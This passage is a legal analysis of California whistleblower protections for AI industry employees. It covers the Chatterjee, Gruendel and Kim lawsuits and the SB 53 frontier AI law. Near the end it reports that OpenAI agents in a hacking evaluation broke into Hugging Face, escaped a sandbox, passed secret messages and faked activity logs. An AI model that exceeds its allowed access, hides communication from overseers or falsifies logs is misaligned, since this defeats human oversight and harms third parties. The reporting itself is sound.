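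Chatterjee cites California laws against securities fraud, theft by false pretenses and conspiracy, and federal laws against mail, wire and securities fraud. He also cites section 1102.5 itself, because he says he told his superiors that Google was retaliating against members of his team. Retaliation against a whistleblower is illegal, so reporting it can be a protected disclosure.

He made his reports inside Google over about 18 months. In September 2020 he objected to a draft message to Company S because he thought it would give the company a false impression. The next month he told his manager and two other senior colleagues that Google could face fraud charges if it kept presenting Morpheus as superior. A November memo to several executives led to an email thread in which he wrote of "potential fraud" against a third party. In June 2021 he wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.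 Most of these people had authority over him or could investigate the problem, so Google would have difficulty arguing that he told the wrong people.

In April 2021 Google gave Chatterjee a written warning for raising concerns in an unprofessional way, including "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". The warning lowered his performance rating and ruled out a promotion that year. In March 2022 a company committee refused to let his team publish a paper with its results. He replied that he would take the matter to Pichai and Alphabet's board, and Google fired him the same month, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). The complaint gives May 23 as the date of the dismissal, which seems to be a mistake, since he had already sued by then.

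### Google's answer

Google argued that the case was an internal matter because it was "a disagreement between scientists over the better way to design computer chips." Employers have made similar arguments since *Patten*, the 2005 school case.

The researchers whom Chatterjee accused have defended their work. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, write that Google has used the method, now called AlphaChip, in several generations of its AI chips. *Nature* investigated complaints about the disputed paper, which it had published, and upheld it in 2024. An internal committee had found in 2022 that the data did not support the paper Chatterjee's team wanted to publish. Chatterjee says the committee was not independent, because its chair reported up to Dean, an author of the *Nature* paper.

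Goldie and colleagues deny any fraud and quote a declaration that a Google investigator filed in the lawsuit. According to the investigator, Chatterjee said he "did not have evidence to support his suspicion of fraud". Chatterjee denies saying this and says he had extensive evidence.

Under *Contreras*, a whistleblower can be wrong about the facts, so a jury would ask whether his belief was reasonable given what he knew at the time and would not have to decide whether AlphaChip works. Google's later use of the method matters less than the test results he had in 2020 and 2021. According to the complaint, a member of the Morpheus team reran one of his team's studies and got consistent results. Eli Collins, a Google vice president, also described him in the email thread as "rationally worried about the negative consequences of overselling a key partner", five months before delivering the written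 warning.

The investigator's account is the most damaging evidence against Chatterjee. If Chatterjee really admitted that he had only a suspicion, he will find it harder to show reasonable cause. But his emails cite test results in detail, which supports his version.

The warning may also weaken Google's defense, because punishing Chatterjee for "uncredible" claims of fraud tied the punishment to what he had reported. If he had reasonable cause to believe his claims, Google would struggle to prove, as section 1102.6 requires, that it had reasons independent of his reports. Otherwise, section 1102.5 does not protect the reports and Google does not need that defense.

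Google could still argue that it objected to his manner, as Sacramento County did in *Vatalaro*. According to the complaint, the warning accused him of calling Morpheus a "train wreck" and a "tire fire". He denies using either phrase and says nobody asked him about them. Even if he used them, a jury might doubt that a large technology company would normally punish a senior manager for that.

### The July 2023 ruling

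On July 19, 2023, Judge Frederick Chung of the Santa Clara County Superior Court issued a tentative ruling that let Chatterjee's whistleblower and wrongful termination claims against Google proceed. California judges often publish a tentative ruling before a hearing so that the losing side can try to change the judge's mind, and Google had that chance the next day. The court had already dismissed some of Chatterjee's other claims at Google's request.

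Chung found that Chatterjee had adequately alleged that Google fired him for refusing to take part in something unlawful. According to Bloomberg, the judge said Google's main argument wrongly assumed that internal personnel matters and reports of unlawful conduct are "always mutually exclusive".

This reasoning should help AI researchers, because many of their legal concerns will look like scientific disagreements. Whether a model passed a safety test may depend on the test's design, and colleagues will argue about it. Under Chung's approach, that argument does not determine whether the employee also reported a suspected crime.

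However, the ruling has limited weight, because a judge at that stage assumes that the allegations are true, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. The press does not appear to have reported a trial, settlement or final judgment since.

If the case reaches a jury, Chatterjee will probably find it easier to win on his reports than on his refusals, because for the reports he needs to prove only that he reasonably believed Google's claims about Morpheus amounted to fraud. To win on the refusals, he would have to prove under *Nejadian* that the claims actually amounted to fraud.

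### *Gruendel v. Figure AI*

Figure AI is a startup that builds humanoid robots for factories and homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued it in federal court in Northern California on November 21, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says he told the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Thubron adds in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that a malfunctioning robot had allegedly cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door.

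Gruendel alleges that Figure fired him on September 2, 2025, a few days after he sent his most detailed written warnings. According to the law firm DDG, the warnings concerned the robots' force and the company's decision to stop seeking safety certification. Figure allegedly told him the reason was a "change in direction".

He makes three claims under California law, including one under section 1102.5. His allegations suggest that Figure may have broken laws in three areas.

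**Workplace safety.** Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'* lists several alleged dangers to Figure's own staff: employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops, and one robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head. California employers have a general duty to keep the workplace safe, and they must also train workers about its hazards and guard dangerous machinery. An employer can breach these duties before anyone gets hurt. Federal workplace regulators have no standard specifically for robots, but Gruendel does not need one if a general rule about machinery or training covers the facts.

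**Product safety.** Gruendel also feared for future customers, but product safety law is a less certain basis for a claim. Federal law requires manufacturers to report dangerous defects in consumer products they have put on the market. A prototype that households can't buy yet does not fit that rule well. Figure also allegedly abandoned a certification for the robot's emergency stop and removed another safety feature because an engineer "did not like the aesthetic". Either step would break the law only if a statute or regulation required the certification or feature, or if the company misled people about it.

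**Investor fraud.** Figure asked Gruendel to prepare a safety plan to show two prospective investors. He warned executives not to weaken it afterward. He alleges that they "gutted" the plan the same month the company closed a large funding round, and that this could have misled the investors. But a company may honestly change its plans, so his claim would be stronger if he could show that executives already meant to drop the plan when they presented it, or that they hid the change from investors who had not yet paid.

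The workplace allegations give Gruendel an advantage that a chatbot tester usually lacks. Figure's robots were already operating near its engineers, so his warning about the robots' force concerned a present danger to employees as well as a possible future danger to customers.

Reporting hazards was Gruendel's job as head of product safety, but that does not disqualify him from the statute's protection, and the chief executive is clearly a permitted recipient of such reports.

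### Figure's answer

Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and said that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court.

That explanation differs from the "change in direction" he says he heard on the day. Both could be true, since a company might drop a project and also think its leader was performing badly. But jurors tend to distrust an employer whose reasons change, which would make the same-decision defense harder to prove. Critical performance reviews from before his warnings would help Figure, as they helped Pfizer.

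Gruendel's lawyer said the case may be among the first whistleblower lawsuits about the safety of humanoid robots. No court appears to have ruled on Gruendel's claims as of December 2026.

### *Kim v. X.AI*

Kim's lawsuit comes closest to the kind of warning that worries AI safety researchers most. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed the *Complaint* (2026) in Santa Clara County on June 9. According to the *Complaint*, Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. After a promotion that December he reported to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, and in July 2025 he moved full-time to the AI safety team.

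His warnings about the company's chatbot, Grok, had two main subjects:

- **Weapons.** In January 2025 Kim told Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that Grok could give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed tougher tests and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Ba allegedly said that "AI safety is useless" and dismissed a concern about anthrax.
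- **Racial bias.** From June 2025 Kim studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently, and he concluded that it did. In August he sent a written report to xAI's legal department. Ba received a copy, and Kim later presented the findings to Elon Musk.

In July 2025, between Kim's early warnings about bias and his written report, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the complaint, this happened because xAI gave the model clumsy instructions instead of fixing the underlying bias, while xAI blamed bad code.

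On Friday, September 12, Kim gave Musk an update on his safety project. He planned to present his work to the company's leaders the following week. On Monday evening, Ba told Kim that the project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting with Ba, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for the dismissal. Hendrycks later told Kim that Ba had repeatedly changed his explanation, according to the complaint.

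xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). SpaceX is also a defendant because it bought xAI in February 2026. It appears that by December neither company had answered publicly and no court had ruled.

If Kim proves these facts, he has good evidence that his reports contributed to his dismissal. He was fired three days after the meeting with Musk, and two of those days were a weekend. Kim has also sued under section 98.6, so he may be able to use the 90-day presumption. Hendrycks would be an important witness, but xAI could question his impartiality because he directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president a week before the lawsuit.

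Kim also claims that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. That would give Ba a second motive, but it should not weaken the retaliation claim, because avoiding an equity payout is unlikely to count as the legitimate reason that a same-decision defense requires.

Reports to Ba, Musk and the head of legal probably count, because Ba supervised Kim, Musk ran the company, and the head of legal could presumably investigate a violation. Reports to Hendrycks alone might not, because an outside adviser may be neither an employee nor someone with authority over Kim. This matters more for the warnings about weapons, which Kim made mainly to Hendrycks and a research team leader, though he says he also raised them with Ba.

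### The laws Kim cites

Kim will probably have more difficulty tying his reports to specific laws. The complaint asserts that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI was breaking the law, but when it names particular laws, it says only that his reports "implicated potential violations" of them.

#### The federal law on weapons information

The federal law on weapons information covers explosives as well as weapons of mass destruction. Kim cites section 842(p)(2)(B) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which requires knowledge, rather than the neighboring paragraph, which requires intent. He therefore doesn't have to argue that xAI wanted anyone to commit violence, but the company must still have known that the recipient of the information planned a violent federal crime.

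The complaint describes the law more broadly than its text allows. It refers to users whom xAI "knew or had reason to know" intended violence, but the statute does not contain the words "had reason to know". Paragraph (B) does not punish a company for carelessly failing to realize that one of its users was dangerous.

Kim warned about what Grok could do for someone planning an attack, but he doesn't identify any particular user who planned one, either. Suppose he had found a conversation in which a user described a planned bombing and Grok explained how to build the device. If he had told Ba, and Ba had knowingly let the same user keep getting instructions, Kim could have reported a suspected crime with much more confidence.

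*Contreras* may still help Kim, since an engineer could easily assume that a company must not supply bomb instructions to the public. But Contreras could point to an official source for his mistake, whereas Kim doesn't explain in his complaint where he got his "understanding" of weapons law.

Kim says he warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts. xAI could also argue that he was predicting a violation rather than reporting one.

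#### California's principles for generative AI

The passage Kim quotes from section 11549.63 of the Government Code covers both subjects of his warnings, so it seems at first to be what he needs. It says that nobody "should be discriminated against" on the basis of race or other protected characteristics in the design or use of AI systems, and it calls for "proactive guardrails" against bioterrorism and other dangers.

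But the passage states principles and does not create a rule for private companies. It comes from a 2024 law about generative AI in state government, which imposes duties on state agencies. A private developer such as xAI therefore could not easily violate it, however biased its chatbot was.

An engineer who read the passage before making his report might reasonably have thought that it prohibited biased AI, much as Contreras misread the printout about equal pay. The complaint does not allege that Kim had read it. If his lawyers found it later, the passage is weak evidence of what he believed in 2025.

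The passage may be more useful for his separate claim of wrongful termination in violation of public policy, because in it the Legislature plainly states a policy. xAI would reply that a policy for state agencies does not govern how a private company trains its models.

Kim might do better with the Unruh Civil Rights Act, a California law that forbids private businesses to discriminate against customers by race. He would generally have to prove that the discrimination was intentional. He would also have to show that Grok treated its own users differently, not just that it made biased statements about racial groups. The complaint does not cite this law, but its list of laws begins with "among other laws", so he may be able to add it.

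#### The unfair competition law

Kim lists California's unfair competition law among the laws that his reports implicated. He also sues under it directly, arguing that firing a whistleblower is itself an unlawful business practice.

As an underlying law, it gives him little that other laws don't. To show that xAI's practices were "unlawful", he has to identify another law that they broke. The argument that unsafe AI is "unfair" is untested and probably weak. To show that the practices were "fraudulent", he needs statements by xAI that were likely to mislead the public. The complaint mentions misinformation from xAI's models, but a chatbot's false answer is different from a company's false claim about its product.

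#### The Consumers Legal Remedies Act

The Consumers Legal Remedies Act fits Kim's account best. It prohibits a business from claiming that its goods or services have characteristics, uses or benefits they lack. Kim says he believed xAI was misrepresenting Grok to consumers as safe, unbiased and accurate.

This law applies to private companies and does not require him to show that xAI knew about a violent user. His study of racial bias could also be good evidence that a claim of fairness was false. If xAI told paying customers that Grok was unbiased while it had a report showing the opposite, he would have a strong argument that he had discovered a violation.

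The argument still has several gaps. The complaint does not quote an advertisement or any other statement that promised consumers an unbiased chatbot. Its nearest example is xAI's claim to be building a "truth-seeking" model, which a court could dismiss as sales talk. The act covers sales and leases to consumers, so it applies more naturally to subscribers than to people who use Grok for free. Some federal judges have also doubted whether software counts as a good or a service under the act.

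Kim also has to persuade a jury that, when he made his reports, he thought xAI was misleading consumers. The complaint describes him telling colleagues that Grok was biased and dangerous and asking for more safety measures, but it doesn't describe him telling them that the company's advertising was false. Sending his report to the legal department helps his case because it suggests he saw a legal problem. A sentence in that report comparing the results with what xAI told customers would have helped much more.

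### The missing European violation

Kim alleges in his complaint that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented aspects of a new coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid tests that European Union rules required, and that Musk had to intervene. This is the complaint's most concrete account of lawbreaking, but Kim does not include it among the violations he pleads under section 1102.5.

His lawyers had good reason to leave it off the list, since section 1102.5 does not cover European rules. Kim also does not allege in the complaint that he reported this incident to anyone, and the statute protects people for reporting an incident, not just for knowing about it.

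The allegation could still help him at trial. If Ba was willing to mislead a regulator to avoid a safety test, a jury may find it easier to believe that he fired an employee who kept asking for such tests.

### The three cases compared

| | Chatterjee | Gruendel | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Exaggerated claims about chip design | Robots able to fracture a skull | Weapons information and racial bias in Grok |
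| **Recipients** | Managers, human resources, chief executive | Chief executive and chief engineer | Supervisor, safety adviser, head of legal, Musk |
| **Best underlying law** | Laws against fraud | Workplace safety law | Consumer protection law |
| **Dismissal** | The month he said he would go to the board | Days after written warnings | Three days after a meeting with Musk |
| **Company's answer** | A disagreement between scientists | Poor performance | None reported |
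| **Court action** | Tentative ruling for him in July 2023 | No ruling reported | No ruling reported |

Chatterjee and Gruendel can rely on firmer laws than Kim can. Fraud is illegal whatever the product, and an employer must protect its workers from a dangerous robot as from any other machine. Kim's warning about biological weapons concerned a far greater potential harm, but the law he cites for it depends on what xAI knew about a particular user's plans. None of the three could have relied on SB 53, which took effect after they had all lost their jobs.

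Relying on a clear law does not guarantee a strong case, though. Chatterjee relies on the clearest laws, but he has to defend his belief against a journal investigation that went against his side and a Google investigator who says he admitted having no evidence. Kim's legal basis is weaker, but his account of the dismissal may be the most persuasive of the three, especially if Hendrycks testifies that Ba kept changing his reason. A jury would consider that account only if Kim's claim survives any challenge to its legal basis.

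The wording of the warnings also matters. Chatterjee used the word "fraud" in writing and named the business partner he thought Google might deceive, so Google can hardly say he never raised a legal issue. Kim's own complaint describes him mostly as an advocate for AI safety. Talking about safety may have been more natural with engineers, but it makes it easier for xAI to say he was arguing about policy.

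Kim would have had a much better claim to protection if he could have tied the danger to a false statement. For example, he could have reported suspected fraud if xAI had told investors or a government customer that Grok had passed tests for biological risks and he knew that nobody had run them.

All three employees reported inside their companies, so their claims depend largely on the 2013 amendments.

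Three lawsuits are too few to show how AI employees usually fare. The plaintiffs were all senior enough to speak directly to executives and willing to sue under their own names. Other employees may have brought similar claims in private arbitration or settled before filing anything, and their cases could look quite different.

Kim's lawsuit may produce the most useful ruling for AI safety staff. If xAI files a demurrer, the judge would have to consider whether his warnings about weapons and bias could support a claim under section 1102.5. But the judge could let the claim proceed on the consumer law alone, without deciding whether section 1102.5 protects an employee who warns that a model could help someone build a weapon.

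## What did California's 2025 frontier AI law change for employees who report?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It imposes safety duties on the most advanced AI developers, so their employees can report a breach under section 1102.5. It also adds sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code, which protect some employees who report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken the law.

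### The new duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) divides the companies it covers into two groups. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Some duties apply to both groups and others only to large developers:

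| Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large frontier developers |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers |
| Summarize risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' role in that report | Large frontier developers |
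| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk assessments for models used internally, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | All frontier developers |
| Report an incident to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All frontier developers |
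| Make no materially false or misleading statements about following the framework | Large frontier developers |

The law bans all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, though the Institute for Law & AI describes the ban as applying only to large developers. The ban excludes good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

The law requires a framework to address ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. It doesn't prescribe any particular test, so an employee has to read her company's framework to find out what it promised.

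The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. Companies report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and only four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or injury
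- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such deception

Only the last of these can occur without anyone coming to harm.

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The act sets no fine for smaller frontier developers, but their employees can still report a breach because section 1102.5 covers suspected violations of law even when they carry no penalty.

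### Which companies the law covers

In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI a large one. That count is now out of date. If xAI was not already a large developer, it probably became one in February, when SpaceX bought it, because SpaceX's revenue now counts toward the total. Anthropic, Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test, and since January all three have released much more capable models that almost certainly took more than 10^26 operations to train.

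That makes at least five probable large frontier developers. The number is uncertain because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used, and the state does not appear to have published a list. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat which companies the law should cover as one of the choices California faces in implementing it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definitions.

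An employee who can't find out her company's computing total may still have reasonable cause to believe the law applies. If the company has published a framework and said it did so to comply with SB 53, the company would have trouble arguing that her belief was unreasonable.

### Reports of danger without a violation

Section 1107.1 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting either a violation of SB 53 or a danger. To have protection for reporting a danger, she must meet several conditions:

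- Her job makes her responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".
- She has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety.
- The danger results from a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
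- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

The section excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than another AI model of this kind. It also excludes lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

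Section 1107.1 should cover the tester whose model could help someone make a biological weapon. Assessing that risk is her job, and she can report her results to the Attorney General even if releasing the model is lawful. The company's best argument would be that the model only repeated information already in textbooks.

It is less clear who else is a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the term could include a large share of a company's staff, since anyone who works on information security helps prevent the theft of model weights. It could also mean only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident favors the broader reading. It includes a theft of weights that causes only property damage, and it covers a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models as well as its largest ones.

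A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. This list is shorter than the one in section 1102.5. It omits the Office of Emergency Services and any in-house lawyer who is not a covered employee and does not supervise her. She can report a violation to either under section 1102.5, but if she has only a danger to report, she should choose someone on the shorter list.

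In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The first question makes little difference, because the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. The second matters more, and an employee who wants to approach Congress would be safer also writing to a federal agency.

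Section 1107.1 is stronger than section 1102.5 in one respect, because it has no exception for trade secrets. A company could still accuse a covered employee of taking more documents than she needed, but it could not use the trade secret exception in section 1102.5(g) to defeat her claim under section 1107.1.

### Remedies for a danger report

Section 1107.1 repeats the burdens of proof from section 1102.6 and allows early injunctions and attorney's fees. It does not mention damages, back pay or reinstatement, and Luskin predicts lawsuits over what employees can recover. The Institute for Law & AI reads SB 53 as extending the Labor Code's existing remedies to covered employees.

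It is unclear whether an employee can recover damages under section 1107.1. Section 1105 preserves an employee's right to damages, but it refers to its own chapter of the Labor Code, and the Legislature put section 1107.1 in a new one. For similar reasons, the $10,000 penalty and the 90-day presumption may not apply to a report that alleges danger but no violation of law. An employee could try suing for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, since section 1107.1 now states a policy on catastrophic risk. If her report also alleged a violation of law, she would have reason to add a claim under section 1102.5.

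### The anonymous channel and gagging contracts

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report.

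An employee may use the anonymous reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under that section if the company punishes her. The law doesn't expressly forbid a company from looking for the source of an anonymous report, and a detailed report about one evaluation may have only three possible authors.

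Covered employees can report outside the company through the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The institute criticizes the lack of confidentiality requirements for reports to the authorities. But according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), existing law requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, though the Attorney General may still share a report with other parts of government.

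Section 1107.1 bars frontier developers from entering into contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports or those that section 1102.5 protects. They must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending one every year and having each employee acknowledge it.

### A skipped evaluation

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its published framework that outside biologists will test whether each major model can help with biological weapons before it is released. Managers then release a model without the test to meet a launch date. Two employees find out. One is a safety researcher who runs the company's biological evaluations. The other is a product engineer who works on the app's payment page and sees the test marked "waived" in the launch checklist.

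Before January 2026, section 1102.5 would not have protected either of them for reporting the broken promise alone. They would have needed another law, such as a consumer protection law that the company had broken by advertising a test it never ran.

Now both can report the skipped test under section 1102.5, because a large frontier developer is legally required to follow its own framework. Neither has to show that the model is dangerous. The engineer could send her manager the relevant line of the framework and a copy of the checklist. If the company describes the test as complete in its transparency report, she can also report a suspected false statement.

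The researcher can also rely on section 1107.1, but for this report it adds only a few advantages, such as having no trade secret exception.

Section 1107.1 makes a bigger difference if the framework leaves outside testing to management's discretion. The company then breaks no promise by skipping the test, and the engineer is in the same position as in 2025. The researcher can still report a danger if she has evidence of one. A missing test does not show that a model is dangerous, so her suspicion alone would probably not be enough. But if she ran an early trial in which the model gave people expert-level help with a pathogen, section 1107.1 would protect her when she sent the results to the Attorney General. It would not protect the engineer if she found the same results and sent them there, because assessing such risks is not her job.

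| Situation | Product engineer | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026: company skips a promised test | Needs another law | Needs another law |
| Since 2026: company skips a promised test | Section 1102.5 | Sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 |
| Since 2026: no promise, but trial results show a catastrophic danger | Needs another law | Section 1107.1 |
| Since 2026: no promise and no evidence of danger | Needs another law | Needs another law |

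Timing could complicate both employees' claims. Section 1107.1 refers to a developer that "has violated" the act, and if the framework requires the test before release, the company arguably hasn't broken that requirement until it releases the model. An objection a week before launch therefore raises the same doubt as any other report of a future violation. The researcher avoids this problem when she reports a danger, because that part of section 1107.1 covers harm that hasn't happened yet.

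The company might also claim that it had changed its framework before the launch and that its 30 days to publish the new version had not run out. An employee who relied on the published version should still have reasonable cause, unless someone told her about the change.

### Critics and supporters

Much of the criticism concerns changes legislators made to SB 53 in its last weeks. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they responded to opponents by removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and limited several kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to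 Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published in December 2025, Winshell argued that the late amendments had narrowed who was eligible for protection.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, defends it as the strongest law he could get. Governor Newsom had vetoed his previous bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. Wiener told the public broadcaster KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a meaningful bill "that he would sign" (*How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). The need for Newsom's signature explains why Wiener compromised, but it doesn't justify leaving out contractors, who often do the testing that reveals a danger.

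Luskin objects that the law protects too few employees and sets the bar for harm too high. According to the Institute for Law & AI, one advantage of limiting coverage to the people responsible for these risks is that their reports are likely to be better informed. But a company can reassign a covered employee, and someone in another department sometimes sees the crucial document, as the product engineer did.

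The thresholds are harder to defend. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths appears not to qualify, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the law could also exclude a model that contributes to hundreds of deaths at different times. Section 1107.1 also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs an AI model to carry out, however damaging, unless the model escapes its user's control.

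A supporter could reply that a high threshold keeps ordinary arguments about risk out of court, and that an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the threshold is met. The reasonable cause standard helps with biological weapons, where it is easy to see how more than 50 people could die, but much less with a new kind of failure whose scale nobody can estimate.

Luskin concludes that the law's vague and narrow terms make it "all but unusable" for whistleblowers. That seems too strong for SB 53 as a whole. An employee who reports a skipped test or a false statement under section 1102.5 doesn't have to be a covered employee or predict how many people might die. The criticism is fairer for reports of danger under section 1107.1.

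Singer and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check their claims. Because legislators dropped mandatory audits from the bill, employees are among the few people who can tell the government that a company's disclosures are false.

### The first year

As of December 2026, no employee appears to have sued under section 1107.1, and the state does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local. The Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized report on covered employees' disclosures from January 2027, which should give the first official evidence of how often they use the law.

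The main test so far came in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. At the same hearing, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also says the incident probably fell below that threshold and those in similar New York and Illinois laws.

An OpenAI employee might still have had grounds to report the company for not notifying the state. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text excludes only deception by a model in a test designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that outside researchers found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. An employee who knew this could reasonably have thought that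 a model had deceived its developer and that the 15-day deadline applied. Her argument would have been weaker after August 10, once a state official had publicly disagreed.

In late August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted mandatory monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stricter cybersecurity rules. The head of an AI control company warned that such rules could burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. The rules would help whistleblowers, because an engineer who found that nobody was monitoring a training run could report a violation before a model escaped.

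Attorney General Rob Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October and invited anyone with information about this or similar incidents to come forward, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 Bonta sued the company. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses it of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. Both reported claims rest on older law rather than SB 53. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that the suit appears to single it out.

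Bonta is seeking a court order and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. SB 53 would have allowed up to $1 million.

The lawsuit may help employees at other AI companies even if the amount of money at stake is small. Although the allegations are unproven, an engineer who sees managers run similar tests without proper controls can cite the Attorney General's position as a reason to believe the practice violates the Unfair Competition Law.

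The federal government could undo what SB 53 added. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a frontier developer's contract with a federal agency. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order seeking a single national AI policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53. If Congress overrode the act, employees could still use section 1102.5, but they would have far fewer AI-specific violations to report.

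### Other recent California AI laws

SB 53 is not the only new source of violations. Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him in 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws*. An employee can report a breach of these laws under section 1102.5 once they take effect, which for most bills signed in September 2026 means January 2027 or later:

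- A law on training data, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish documentation about the data they used.
- SB 1119 protects children who use companion chatbots and requires independent child safety audits of the companies that run them.
- SB 867 regulates toys that contain chatbots.
- SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* explains.
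- SB 923 extends the right to have a business delete personal information to data it obtained from other sources, which could include data an AI developer bought for training.
- SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.
- AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence and integrity.

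Several of these laws cover companies that SB 53 does not. An engineer at a small startup that makes a chatbot for children could report that the company had skipped its child safety audit, even if she never works on a frontier model. The auditing laws could also help some of the outside evaluators whom SB 53 leaves out. If a client pressures an auditor to change a finding, an employee of the auditing firm may be able to report a breach of the independence standards.
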